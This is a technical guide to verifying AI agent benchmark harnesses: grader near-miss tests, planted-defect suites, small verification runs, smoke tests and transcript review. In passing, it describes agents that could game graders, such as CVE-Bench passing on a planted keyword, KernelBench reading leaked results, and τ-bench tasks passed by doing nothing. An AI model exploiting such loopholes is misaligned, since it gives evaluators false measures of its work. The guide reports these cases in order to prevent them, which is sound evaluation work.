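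Evaluators need to test a grader with agents that do almost the right thing, as well as with an agent that does nothing. *CFAgentBench* reports that a do-nothing agent scored zero on all forty tasks. This shows that inaction doesn't solve the tasks, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that none can be solved by accident. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* took a transcript that passes τ-bench, changed the meaning of one database entry without changing its format, and confirmed that the altered transcript failed. A wrong answer in the correct format also failed. *Beyond Executable Models* (2026), which tests agents that build simulations of physical systems, checks its grader with simulations that run properly but behave incorrectly.

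Ideally, each deliberately wrong agent breaks one requirement and fails for that reason alone, as *AGIBenchmark* requires of all its wrong agents. Otherwise, an agent meant to test the text check might fail because of an unrelated database error, and the evaluators would learn nothing about the text check.

Near misses are useful because graders often check for a sign of success instead of success itself. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites, looked for the word SLEEP in a database's log as evidence that an agent had made the database pause. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated performance by 32.5%. A script that put the word in a query without causing a pause would have exposed the fault before any model was called.

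The same method can test whether the grader finds an answer in different styles of reply. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) checked its answer extraction on 13 formats, with variations in punctuation and markup. A similar list for lm_eval's mathematics test could have included an answer with a dollar sign. But the method only covers formats that evaluators think of, and models regularly produce ones that nobody expected.

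### Grading twice, then resetting

Grading an episode twice shows whether the grader changes what it grades, but the effect depends on the episode. With τ-bench's original grader, the verdict changes from fail to pass if a wrong database state was the agent's only mistake. If the agent solved the task, both verdicts are passes and only the list of actions changes. Evaluators should try both kinds of episode and compare the database and the list of actions as well as the verdict. In Chen's experiments, a simpler version that compared only the two verdicts caught none of 57 planted defects.

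Grading the same code repeatedly can also reveal unreliable tests, though two runs are often too few. Otterson accepted a generated test only if it passed twice on correct code. A test that fails a third of the time has a 44% chance of passing twice and a 13% chance of passing five times. Repeated grading can't reveal a grader that makes the same mistake every time.

Evaluators can check the reset by taking a snapshot of the environment, running a reference solution that changes it, resetting it and comparing a second snapshot with the first. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, builds each environment twice from a clean state and compares the files, calendars, reminders, notes and email, which shows that the setup is repeatable. Running an episode between the snapshots also tests whether the harness removes an agent's changes. Some differences, such as creation times,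 are harmless, but evaluators should list these exceptions by name.

*STAGE-Claw* combines this check with three others into a score out of 100 and accepts tasks above 80. Depending on how the checks are weighted, a task could pass even if its environment doesn't rebuild properly. In a test for harness faults, a failed reset should stop the run regardless of the other results.

A snapshot covers only what someone chose to include. KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast code for graphics chips, ran the correct program first and left its results in the chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them. Comparing files before and after a run would not have revealed this.

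### Planting defects to test the checks

All these checks could pass because the harness works or because the checks are broken. Evaluators can tell which by using fault injection, in which they put a known defect into the harness, run the checks, and see whether any fail. For example, they might change one line of the grader so that it passes every episode. The check that uses the do-nothing agent should then fail. If it doesn't, that check isn't working. Afterwards, they remove the defect and confirm that the check passes again.

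*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* includes a small example. A scripted perfect agent passed all 200 episodes with the correct software. The same agent passed none of 15 episodes when it had to work through a module the experimenters had corrupted.

Chen did this more systematically for τ-bench with a suite of eight checks. Five are invariants, which are properties that should hold for every episode, and three are controls with known answers. The suite must be able to create a fresh environment, fingerprint its state, call the grader, and locate the grader's code so that it can plant a defect there.

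Chen planted seven kinds of defect:

- The grader changes the database and never restores it.
- It restores the database only if grading finishes without a crash.
- It restores the database but not the list of actions.
- Its verdict depends on the order in which it scores episodes.
- It passes everything.
- It ignores the database.
- It rejects acceptable variations in the wording of an answer.

Chen wrote 21 versions of these defects and planted each one in the graders for τ-bench's shop tasks, its airline tasks and an artificial set of tasks, for a total of 63 cases. A separate test showed that the altered grader behaved differently from the original in 57 of them. The suite caught 54 of those 57 and flagged nothing in the grader without a planted defect, which already included Chen's repair for the database fault described earlier. When Chen restored that fault, the suite detected it on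 every task sampled from both τ-bench domains.

| What the check requires | Cases that no other check caught |
|---|---|
| Grading leaves the state unchanged | 0 |
| A second grading gives the same verdict and leaves the same state | 0 |
| The order of scoring doesn't affect the verdict | 9 |
| If the grader crashes, it restores the state and reports the error | 6 |
| After the episode ends, the environment still holds the agent's final state, with no added actions | 0 |
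| An agent that does nothing, or only says the required words, fails | 15 |
| The reference solution passes | 0 |
| The grader accepts a permitted alternative spelling | 5 |

A zero in the table means that other checks caught the same defects. The reference solution is still worth running, because Chen planted defects only in the grader, and the reference solution is especially useful for finding problems elsewhere, such as a missing order.

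Chen also built a basic suite from simpler versions of the same checks, and it caught 34 of the 57 cases. The full suite took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long as the basic one, about 11 minutes instead of 6 on the shop tasks and 25 instead of 14 on the airline tasks. That extra time is small compared with the time it takes to run 4,320 episodes and then correct their scores.

### What Chen's suite missed

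The three missed cases were the same defect, one in each of the three graders. The altered grader hid its own crashes, so the check for crashes had none to examine and recorded "not applicable". Evaluators should investigate any check that reports "not applicable" when they expected it to run.

The suite also missed a real fault that was not among the 57 cases. τ-bench's lenient text check would accept 1200 where the task required 120. None of the suite's agents gave a nearly correct number, and Chen found that the suite produced the same results whether or not the grader had this fault.

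One of the tests used to confirm that each planted defect changed the grader's behaviour had a bug itself. The first version of the test for scoring order cleared the grader's memory between episodes, which removed the effect it was supposed to detect. An outside reviewer found the mistake, and Chen corrected it before the comparison with the basic suite.

The suite caught 54 of 57 planted defects, but that 95% rate may not hold for unknown defects, because Chen wrote both the checks and the defects, and the shop and airline tasks share the same grading code. Chen also tried the suite on AppWorld, an independently written benchmark, and could not get it to work. AppWorld creates the correct final state only inside its own program, so an outside harness can't use that state to test the grader. Of 21 held-out tasks, three seemed usable but turned out to be false positives. Chen reports no detection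 rate for AppWorld. Anyone who wants to use the suite on another benchmark first has to check that the benchmark makes the correct final state available.

### Scripted replies for the scaffold

Replaying correct actions may bypass the code that interprets a model's replies. Evaluators can test that code by giving the scaffold prewritten replies in each provider's format, including two tool calls at once, a malformed call and an empty message. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, one of the four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench runs only the first of several simultaneous tool calls and ends the episode after a malformed one, while another lets the agent continue after the same error. Prewritten replies would reveal both of the first scaffold's rules before they affected a model that often makes several calls at once.

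Such tests are hard to write well. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) collected 250 bugs that developers had found and fixed in the parts of scaffolds that depend on a model's output. The paper's automatic test generator caught 43 of them, while the best existing method caught 2. Some of the generator's false alarms came from inputs that the real software would never produce. Because the bugs are real rather than planted, the low detection rate is probably a better guide than Chen's result to how many bugs tests can miss, at least in this part of the software.

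### What Otterson caught before and after paying

Otterson added a dry-run validator partway through the study of software tests described earlier. Before any model ran, the validator found mistakes in the lists of files to test and a failure in the sandbox, the isolated copy of the code in which the tests ran. That failure would have silently recorded every planted defect as unchecked. Otterson later added a must-catch probe, which adds a new test that has to catch a defect. If the test doesn't catch it, the sandbox isn't picking up new tests. From then on, Otterson tried every change to the file lists in a free dry run first.

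Two other faults appeared only after Otterson had paid for runs. In one, the testing software crashed and the harness recorded that every defect had survived, which looked like a legitimate score of zero. In the other, a mistake in a file list stopped the sandbox from picking up the tests that the models had written. The must-catch probe checks for this second fault, but it apparently came too late for those runs. The two faults invalidated several runs, including two that Otterson had already counted as data.

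The first experiment had $11.05 in recorded costs, but only $4.23 of that paid for runs that counted. The other $6.82 went to invalid and repeated runs, partly because of the output cap. A dry run can't show that a cap cuts off a model's replies, because it doesn't call a model.

In the second experiment, $15.34 of the $15.47 spent went on runs that counted. Otterson had already fixed the earlier faults by then, so the free checks were not the only reason. But one of them saved money directly. Before paying for a critic, the harness measured the starting tests again and compared the result with the stored one. In one case the two results differed because a test that had passed twice on correct code was unreliable. The harness stopped before spending anything on that critic, so the only money wasted was the 13 cents Otterson had paid for the original starting tests, which were then replaced.

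## Small verification runs before the full evaluation

Some faults, such as Otterson's output cap, appear only when a real model replies. Evaluators can look for them with a verification run, a small run that uses the real models and the final configuration. This run is meant to check the harness, so evaluators should not treat its scores as early results.

Evaluators should begin with small runs on subsets of the tasks, then alternate small debugging runs with larger validation runs until they trust the configuration, and only then start the full run. NAAIMES recommends this in a guide the network completed in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The early runs should show that the harness captures its logs and that results are roughly in the expected range. NAAIMES also advises labelling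 every log with the purpose of the run, which makes evaluators less likely to include debugging episodes in the final average.

Agent evaluations are formally outside the guide's scope, although NAAIMES says that many of its practices apply to them too. It refers readers to other documents, including NIST AI 800-2, for the extra problems that agents raise, such as scaffold and sandbox design. NIST AI 800-2 covers agents but is a draft. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March, according to the agency's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST appears not to have published a final version by early December. NAAIMES gives no figures for how many faults small runs catch, so the case for small runs rests on arithmetic and individual studies.

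### What a late discovery costs

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of nine models on nine benchmarks. Its 21,730 episodes cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each. After paying for many of these runs, the researchers found by analysing transcripts that one of the scaffolds for τ-bench's airline tasks had access to leaked data, and they had to exclude all of that scaffold's results. Reading a few of its transcripts at the start might have revealed the problem for a few dollars.

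HAL runs episodes on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours. At that speed, a fault can spoil the whole evaluation before anyone has read a transcript.

At HAL's average price, running five episodes for each of the 81 combinations of model and benchmark would have cost about $750, or 2% of the total, and running thirty for each would have cost about $4,500, or 11%. It makes sense to run five first, fix any problems, and run thirty only after five in a row have no problems.

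### Choosing the episodes

The verification run needs episodes from every model, because many faults affect only one model. Kapoor and colleagues report that several scaffolds broke when OpenAI stopped accepting one parameter for o3 and o4-mini. GPT-5's reasoning setting also didn't work at first in LiteLLM, the library that HAL uses to call different providers. A trial with only Claude would not have revealed either problem. Evaluators can use the cheapest model for their first debugging attempts, since a million output tokens cost $75 from Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 from Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the verification run itself should include every model.

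The verification run should use the same configuration as the full run, including the provider, the limits and the number of episodes running at once. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name or telling users, so the verification run should also take place shortly before the full run.

Together, the tasks should use every tool and every part of the grader. Choosing them at random is inefficient. If 4% of tasks need a certain tool, 30 random tasks have a 29% chance of including none of them. Evaluators can find a suitable task right away by searching the reference solutions for that tool. A few random tasks are still useful for finding unexpected faults.

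A small verification run should include some tasks that the models can probably solve. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) tested agents built on Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, for a software repair competition. One unchanged agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each and never solved 83 of them. Five tasks from those 83 would have produced five failures whether or not the grader worked.

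At least one episode per model should be long, because some parts of a scaffold run only once the history is long. Nguyen deliberately changed the rule for when the scaffold summarises the history, and 12.3% of episodes then failed because the prompt exceeded the server's limit. No episodes failed this way with the correct rule. Five random episodes would have had a 48% chance of including at least one of these failures, and five short ones might have had almost no chance.

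### Reading transcripts and setting pass conditions

Evaluators should read the transcripts of a verification run, because its scores can look normal when something is wrong. In Nguyen's first setup, the scaffold mislabeled the tool results it passed to the model. The agent solved 3 and 5 of 24 tasks in two runs, and 4 in both runs on the competition's type of machine, so the fault was not visible in the scores. Nguyen confirmed the wrong label by rebuilding the prompts and comparing their lengths with the server's token counts, which matched for 106 of 114 prompts with the wrong label and for none with the right one.

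This fault may have done little harm. In a later experiment with 4,620 episodes, Nguyen tested it along with three other differences in the prompts and detected no effect on the share of tasks solved, although a drop of up to about 5 points remains possible for one of the four. Nguyen still recommends checking the prompts, because that takes much less work than running thousands of episodes to find out whether a difference matters.

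Evaluators should write down what counts as passing before they start. Afterwards, it is easy to explain away an odd result, especially when everyone is waiting for the full run. Most of the faults described so far suggest a condition:

| Pass condition | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Every episode reached the grader, or the harness recorded why not | A scaffold that exits before grading starts |
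| The provider's replies name the requested model | Another model answering in its place |
| No reply stopped at a token limit that the evaluators did not intend | A forgotten output cap |
| Every tool returned a usable result at least once | A missing file, account or permission |
| A person who reads the transcript agrees with the verdict | A grader that rejects good work or accepts bad work |
| The stored verdict matches the grader's output | A default value that turns failures into successes |
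| The recorded cost matches the provider's bill | Calls counted twice |

If a condition fails, the evaluators should find the cause, fix it and start again with five episodes. Clean episodes from before the fix no longer count, because they came from a different version of the harness.

### How many episodes it takes to see a fault

Suppose a fault affects a share f of episodes, independently of each other. The chance that it appears at least once in n episodes is

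> 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

HAL's Generalist scaffold, which left about half of its airline episodes ungraded, is an easy case. With f = 50%, five episodes have a 97% chance of including at least one that never reached the grader. Rarer faults need many more:

| Share of episodes affected | Episodes needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fault | Chance that 30 episodes miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | Under 0.1% |
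| 20% | 14 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 29 | 4% |
| 5.8% | 51 | 17% |
| 3% | 99 | 40% |
| 1% | 299 | 74% |

The 5.8% row matches the rate of container errors that Anthropic measured under strict memory limits. An evaluator who ran 30 episodes under those limits would have had about a one in six chance of seeing no errors.

By the same formula, if 30 episodes contain no faults, evaluators can rule out, with 95% confidence, only faults that affect more than about 10% of episodes. A fault can change a model's score by no more than the share of episodes it affects, so a false gap of about 10 points is still possible after 30 clean episodes per model. To rule out a fault that could lower one model's score by 3 points, at the same confidence level, evaluators need 99 clean episodes with that model.

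These figures are optimistic because they apply only if a reader recognises the fault every time it occurs. If the reader notices it only half the time, a fault in 5.8% of episodes takes 102 episodes to find instead of 51.

The figures also assume that the episodes are independent. Ten attempts at each of three tasks make 30 episodes, but if a fault depends on the task, they provide only three chances to find it. Running many tasks once is therefore better than running a few tasks many times. Even then, a small run will usually miss faults that affect only a handful of tasks. For example, a random sample of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Pro has only a 12% chance of including at least one of the three that always failed on Amazon's servers. However, faults in so few tasks barely change a score.

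### Why a verification run can't rank models

Measuring a small difference between two models takes far more episodes than finding a common fault. Suppose one model solves 51.5% of tasks and another 48.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this 3-point gap with a test at the 5% level, evaluators need

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.03² ≈ 4,400

independent episodes per model. Comparing the models task by task reduces this number, but not to 30. With 30 episodes each, two equally good models that solve half of all tasks will differ by three or more successes about half the time.

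Nguyen's pilot runs show that such small samples can mislead. In one pilot, four modified versions of the agent attempted the same 15 tasks and solved 3, 7, 6 and 6. The version that solved 7 later did worse than the unmodified agent when each attempted 48 tasks twice. Nguyen ran the pilots to find versions that did not work, and says that they "ranked nothing". In a separate experiment, four agents each ran 16 episodes and solved 7, 6, 5 and 2, and Nguyen concluded that such a run can't rank prompts for this model either.

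Even the larger test was unreliable. Nguyen used it three times, each time choosing the best new version and running it against the unmodified agent on tasks that the test had not included:

| New version chosen | Lead over the unmodified agent in the 48-task test | Lead on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First | +6.2 points | −0.35 points |
| Second | +1.0 point | −0.39 points |
| Third | +5.2 points | +4.10 points |

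The third version's lead on the other tasks also missed the threshold Nguyen had set in advance (p = 0.04, where the rule required 0.025). The highest-scoring of several versions has usually benefited from luck. Nguyen estimates that if five new versions were all exactly as good as the original, the highest-scoring one would still lead it by 2.4 points on average in this test.

Nguyen estimates that ranking versions on tasks like these would take about 830 episodes per version. This is lower than 4,400 partly because all versions attempt the same tasks, and the unmodified agent never solved 34 of the 48, so those 34 add little noise. The estimate also covers only whether the ranking would repeat on the same tasks.

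The score from a verification run can still reveal a serious fault. If a model should solve about 60% of tasks, it will solve between 13 and 23 of 30 random ones about 96% of the time. A fault that halved the model's true success rate would push the result below 13 about 92% of the time. Evaluators can therefore use 13 to 23 as a pass condition if they choose the tasks at random and have some reason to expect 60%. NAAIMES suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores to catch a badly served model, using an exploratory set of only two to five items. A set that small would expose a model that can barely answer, but not one that has lost 10 points to quantisation.

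### Four gates and a smoke test

The *SURE-EVAL* framework (Peng, Du and colleagues, 2026) requires a smoke test, a quick trial of the whole system, before every full run. It evaluates speech and audio models, not agents, but these models are also hard to set up because each comes with its own software and output format.

In SURE-EVAL, a coding agent first installs the model. The installation must then pass four gates in order:

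1. The model's software loads without errors.
2. The intended weights load onto the intended hardware.
3. The model produces an output for one small input.
4. The output contains the fields and files that the scoring programs expect.

Checking the gates in order prevents a later success from hiding an earlier failure. For instance, a model that loaded the wrong weights has not passed, even if it produces an output. The coding agent is also not allowed to loosen the required output format to get a model through the fourth gate.

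Peng and colleagues compared OpenAI's Codex with and without this procedure on 18 published models. Codex prepared 12 of them correctly at the first attempt without the procedure and all 18 with it. If the procedure made no difference, the six models where the results differed would all favour the same side only about 3% of the time. However, Codex had only one attempt per model in each condition, and the result doesn't isolate the effect of the gates because the procedure also included instructions and a way of managing memory. The comparison may also have favoured the procedure, because success meant passing the same four gates that the procedure set out, while Codex alone received only a general instruction to build and check a working interface.

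After the fourth gate, SURE-EVAL fixes the dataset, the model's settings, the scoring programs and the locations of the output files. The smoke test then runs a small amount of data through this setup. It checks that the harness can read a record, the model returns a valid output, the text-standardising program accepts that output, and the scoring program reports a result. If any step fails, the run stops. Changing the dataset, a setting or a scoring rule creates a new run with a new identity, so nobody can repair one part and report the score as if nothing had changed.

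A smoke test like this shows that the parts fit together, but not that the score is right. In the main results, MOSS-Transcribe-preview-2B had an error rate of 1.5% on a set of English recordings and 79.9% on a Mandarin set. Another model had an error rate of 1.6% on the same Mandarin set. Peng and colleagues note that some of the models have limited Chinese support, and that SURE-EVAL does not switch a model to a more favourable language mode. The high error rate could therefore come from the model or from its settings, and the output would have been validly formatted either way. To catch a wrong language setting, evaluators would also need to check the content, for example by requiring the model to transcribe a clear Mandarin sentence correctly.

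### A smoke phase that lasted 65 hours

Long episodes need a longer trial run. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Kim (2026) gave 16 separate sessions of Claude Opus 5 up to a week each to search a database of 12,499 porous materials for the one that stores methane best. Before the main experiment, two agents tried out the system for 65.5 hours on a smaller database. Kim had decided in advance to leave their results out of the analysis.

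The trial exposed more than a dozen faults in which an apparent sign of success did not show that the step had worked. The simulation program exited normally after a fatal error in its input. The program that prepared each agent's files would have supplied the wrong database while reporting that it had verified the files. A watchdog meant to detect dead sessions had never run on a live session. Kim then adopted the rule that success must be judged from the output itself, for example by checking that a simulation's result file exists.

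Other problems concerned time and money. One agent lost 39.2 of its hours because nobody answered a dialog box about an account limit. Files that were supposed to show activity kept changing even when a session was blocked or dead, so in the main experiment Kim instead checked whether the transcript was growing. The cluster's job scheduler had also recorded less than half of the computing time the agents used. If undetected, such an error could give one agent twice the intended budget.

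A scripted dry run without a model could have revealed several of these faults by comparing the supplied database with the intended one, or by feeding the simulation a broken input. The account limit and the misleading activity signals depended on a live session running for many hours, so two five-minute episodes would probably have missed both.

The smoke phase ran its agents in interactive windows and the main run did not, so the smoke phase did not test the final configuration. Kim therefore added a launch gate: one agent started alone under the final configuration and had to meet nine conditions before the other 15 started in two waves. The conditions included a growing transcript, a verified database, completed simulation jobs and meter readings above zero.

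The agent that passed the gate stayed in the experiment, but it received revised instructions partway through its work. Kim revised the instructions three times before the other agents started, so they had the revisions from the beginning. None of the revisions changed the scientific task. But in a comparison between models, treating one episode differently could create a false difference, so it is safer to discard the verification episodes and run those tasks again.

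### Faults that appear only at full scale

Kim's main experiment still had faults that neither trial had revealed. A failure in a shared directory delivered one agent's draft report to a second agent and overwrote a third agent's file. Both affected agents noticed the material wasn't theirs and set it aside, and no reported value changed. A trial with two agents was unlikely to reveal this fault, because two agents form only one pair that can interfere with each other, while 16 form 120. The launch gate ran a single agent, so it could not have revealed the fault. Ten agents also lost between 14 and 25 hours each to faults in the program that managed the sessions, and Kim restored the time by extending their deadlines.

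Nguyen's experiment with 4,620 episodes stopped three times. It first stopped after 967 episodes, when the program running them reached the operating system's limit on open files. It stopped again 378 episodes later, when something else on the shared machine ended the run. After another 3,074 episodes, the machine ran out of memory and the operating system shut down the model server. A verification run of 30 or even 300 episodes would not have reached the limit on open files.

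These stops did little damage because they were obvious. Nguyen resumed each time with episodes that had not started, and reran the 24 that had been interrupted. A scale fault is more dangerous when the run continues. If hundreds of episodes share one account, the provider may refuse requests that it accepted when only five were running. A harness that counts those refusals as failures will then report a lower score without raising an error.

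Evaluators can find some of these faults by running as many episodes in parallel in the last verification run as they will in the full evaluation. This briefly tests rate limits, shared folders and memory under full load. The run is too short to test for failures that build up over thousands of episodes, such as those caused by files the harness never closes, but evaluators can look for early signs by recording the number of open files, memory use and disk use and checking whether they rise steadily. If a harness leaves one more file open after each episode, 100 episodes are enough to show the trend.

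### Keeping debugging tasks out of the score

Evaluators learn about tasks while they debug, which can affect the final score if the same tasks count towards it. According to NAAIMES, one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work is adjusting an evaluation on the data used for the final results. The guide recommends three sets with no tasks in common: an exploratory set of two to five tasks, a tuning set of 70 to 80%, and an evaluation set of 20 to 30% that nobody looks at until the end. It offers these percentages only as a starting point.

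This split is impractical for many agent benchmarks because they have too few tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so the evaluation set would contain 18 to 27 of them. With 22 tasks, a score of 60% would have a standard error of more than 10 points, which is larger than the error the split removes.

How strictly evaluators need to separate debugging tasks from final tasks depends on what they change. Repairing a missing file or a crashed grader makes the harness do what its operators already intended, and the repair applies to every model. Rewriting a prompt until one model scores higher is tuning, and Nguyen's results show how much of such a gain can disappear on new tasks. I think evaluators with a small benchmark can reasonably reuse a few debugging tasks in the final run if they make only repairs, apply them to every model and publish a list.

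Even correct repairs can introduce bias, because people look harder for faults when a result surprises them. Suppose evaluators expect model A to beat model B. If A does badly in the verification run, they read its transcripts closely and repair the faults they find, but if B does badly, they accept the result. The harness then works better for A, even though every repair was correct. Evaluators can reduce this bias by deciding in advance how many transcripts from each model they will read, whatever the scores.

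Evaluators can debug on tasks from outside the benchmark's scored set. They can write a few imitations that use the same tools and grader, or take tasks from another benchmark that runs in the same harness. They can also permanently set aside five or ten of the benchmark's own tasks and publish the score on the rest, though that score won't be comparable with scores on the full benchmark.

Keeping tasks separate over a long project uses them up. Nguyen started with 579 tasks on which the reference solution passed and an empty answer failed. By the end, experiments had used 479 of them, and 68 of the remaining 100 came from one software project. Nguyen had to test the third version of the agent on the same 128 tasks as the second, after seeing the second version's result. Before that test, Nguyen recorded the reuse and what earlier runs on those tasks had contributed to the new version, so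 readers can judge how much to trust the 4.10-point gain.

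## Checks during and after the full run

A full run has enough episodes to reveal faults that a verification run would probably miss. A fault in 1% of episodes, for example, should affect about five of 500. Nobody will read all 500 transcripts closely, so the harness should count certain events for each model to help evaluators choose which transcripts to open.

### Counts for each model

| What to count | Signs of a fault in the harness | Signs of a weak model |
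|---|---|---|
| Episodes with no stored result | The gaps share a machine or an hour | None, because a weak model still leaves a transcript |
| Episodes that never reached the grader | The agent finished, but there is no verdict | The agent used up its steps |
| Replies that stopped at the output limit | Useful work breaks off in the middle | The model repeats itself until the limit |
| Tool errors | Correct calls fail | The calls name tools or arguments that don't exist |
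| Timeouts | The provider or a download was slow | The agent repeats a command that cannot work |
| Refusals | The provider's filter blocks harmless requests | The model itself declines the task |

If these counts differ between models, something may be wrong, but some differences arise by chance. Suppose 10 of model A's 500 episodes time out and 25 of model B's do. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 1% of the time. Evaluators who compare six counts across ten models make 270 pairwise comparisons, so they should expect two or three differences of that size even if nothing is wrong.

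Evaluators can watch the counts during the run, preferably with the scores hidden. If they see the scores too, they may stop to investigate only when their preferred model is losing. Running the models' episodes in mixed order also helps, because a temporary problem on the evaluators' machines then affects every model.

The graded fraction limits how wrong a score can be because of missing verdicts. If s is the score with ungraded episodes counted as failures, and g is the graded fraction, the score with every episode graded must lie between

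> s and s + (1 − g)

HAL's Generalist scaffold scored 30% on the airline tasks in Liu's comparison, but only 51% of its episodes were graded. Depending on the results of the other 49%, its score could have been anywhere from 30% to 79%. After re-grading, it was 43%.

Missing episodes can change a comparison even when the harness works. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) compared public results for two coding agents, SWE-agent and Agentless, which used the same version of GPT-4o on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted nothing for 50 problems and Agentless for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing submissions count as failures and by 13.3 if they are left out. They should count as failures if SWE-agent gave up, but not if its container crashed.

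### Telling a fault from a weakness

The UK AI Security Institute found a large difference in refusals when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* (2025). Nine models from two unnamed developers had each attempted 71 hacking challenges ten times. In each challenge, the agent had to find and submit a hidden string. The researchers first read some failed attempts, then measured the length and contents of the transcripts.

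About 30% of the transcripts from model B4 were roughly 800 messages long. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were refusals, which B4 usually entered into the tool for submitting the hidden string. It called that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A simple count of tool use would not have revealed the problem, because B4 called a tool in nearly every message, and none of its developer's other four models did.

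The Institute concluded that it could not tell whether B4 was able to solve the challenges it had refused. To find out, evaluators would have to rerun those challenges with a different prompt or scaffold. Refusals should count as failures when the claim is about what the model does when asked, but they don't show what it could do for someone who got around them.

Evaluators can check many other errors by repeating the failed step without the model. For example, a script can resend a failed tool call in a fresh environment. If a correct call fails again, the cause is probably the tool or the environment, but a call with an invented argument was the model's mistake. For replies that reached an unintended limit, evaluators can raise the limit and rerun a sample of episodes from each model.

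The pattern of errors can also help distinguish harness faults from a weak model. Errors from harness faults tend to cluster around a particular machine, provider, tool or time of day, while a weak model's errors tend to increase as tasks get harder. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost no agent solved and on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. Difficulty alone doesn't explain why better agents would do worse.

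Evaluators should compare how often an error occurs in failed and successful episodes. In HAL's transcripts from SciCode, the scientific programming benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found tool errors in 98% of episodes where the agent solved no part of the task and in all episodes where it solved some part. Tool errors therefore do not explain the failures. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published research, obstacles such as packages that would not install appeared in 40% of failures and 11% of successes. These obstacles are a plausible cause of failure, but harder tasks may also give an agent more chances to meet one. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether an agent would have succeeded without the obstacle.

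### What transcripts reveal that counts do not

Some faults produce no unusual counts, such as the leaked data in one of HAL's airline scaffolds, mentioned earlier. The scaffold came from the benchmark's official repository and puts solved examples in the prompt. Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 on runs with it before an automated review of the transcripts revealed that the examples included tasks from the test.

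The scores would have given little reason to suspect a leak. According to Liu's figures for 41 of the tasks, the leaking scaffold scored higher than Tool-Calling with five of nine models and lower with the other four. Its average was only about 2 points higher. The researchers could have found the leak before the first run, at no cost, by comparing the file of examples with the benchmark's tasks, but they had trusted the official code.

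Transcripts can also show that two parts of the harness give an agent conflicting instructions. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, tells agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information. The scaffold in HAL told them to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models followed the scaffold and explained why they were abstaining, and the grader marked the explanation as a wrong answer. This fault lowers scores more for models that often abstain than for models that guess.

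Kirgis and colleagues used transcripts from 13 models to review the airline tasks. For each failed episode, they gave two language models the instructions, the transcript and the reference answer, and asked whether the benchmark had caused the failure. They then checked each task by hand. They found problems in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had reference answers that broke the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. After they removed these tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

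Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had hidden about half of the agents' ability, but the agents consistently solved about 10 tasks both before the correction (20.8% of 50) and after it (40% of 25). The rate rose because the correction removed the faulty half of the tasks, which the agents had almost never solved consistently.

The automated readers also examined only failures, so they could find correct work that the grader rejected but not bad work that it accepted, such as the τ-bench tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Evaluators should also read successes, which may reveal that an agent exploited a loophole.

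*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests which transcripts to review, including successes that took suspiciously few steps, episodes that ended near a limit, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. It also recommends checking that every model has the same number of transcripts. Evaluators should add a random sample for each model, because targeted samples find faults well but give a poor estimate of how common those faults are.

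### Checking automated readers against people

A language model can read far more transcripts than a person can. The UK AI Security Institute paid about £30 to have a model check 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement, so checking all 6,390 transcripts would have cost about £2,100. A model makes mistakes, so evaluators need to compare some of its labels with labels from people.

Two figures describe its accuracy. Precision is the share of its flags that people confirm, and recall is the share of the real cases that it finds. Kirgis and colleagues compared three other reviews of the airline tasks with their own:

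| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| A team at Amazon, by hand | 24 | 83% | 80% |

The automated readers found nearly all of the faulty tasks, but about a third of their flags were wrong. This makes them useful for choosing which tasks a person should read, but not for removing tasks automatically. The readers' recall may be overstated, because Kirgis and colleagues started their review from automated flags. The Amazon team disagreed with that review on nine tasks, so human labels are not a perfect standard either.

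With both figures, evaluators can correct a raw count:

> estimated number of real cases = number flagged × precision / recall

For GPT-5, this gives 35 × 0.66 / 0.92, or about 25. The correction works on other transcripts only if the reader is about as accurate on them. Kapoor and colleagues measured precision for three of their checks, using 31 to 49 flagged transcripts for each, and got 87%, 94% and 100%. They did not measure recall, because finding missed cases means reading long, unflagged transcripts. Their counts could therefore be too low by an unknown amount.

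An automated reader can create a false difference if it is more accurate on one model than on another. Suppose two models each refuse 10% of tasks, but the reader finds 95% of one model's refusals and 60% of the other's. It will report refusal rates of 9.5% and 6%. Dubois and colleagues warn that automated readers sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. Evaluators should therefore measure the reader's precision and recall separately for each model, by comparing its labels with those of people who haven't seen them.

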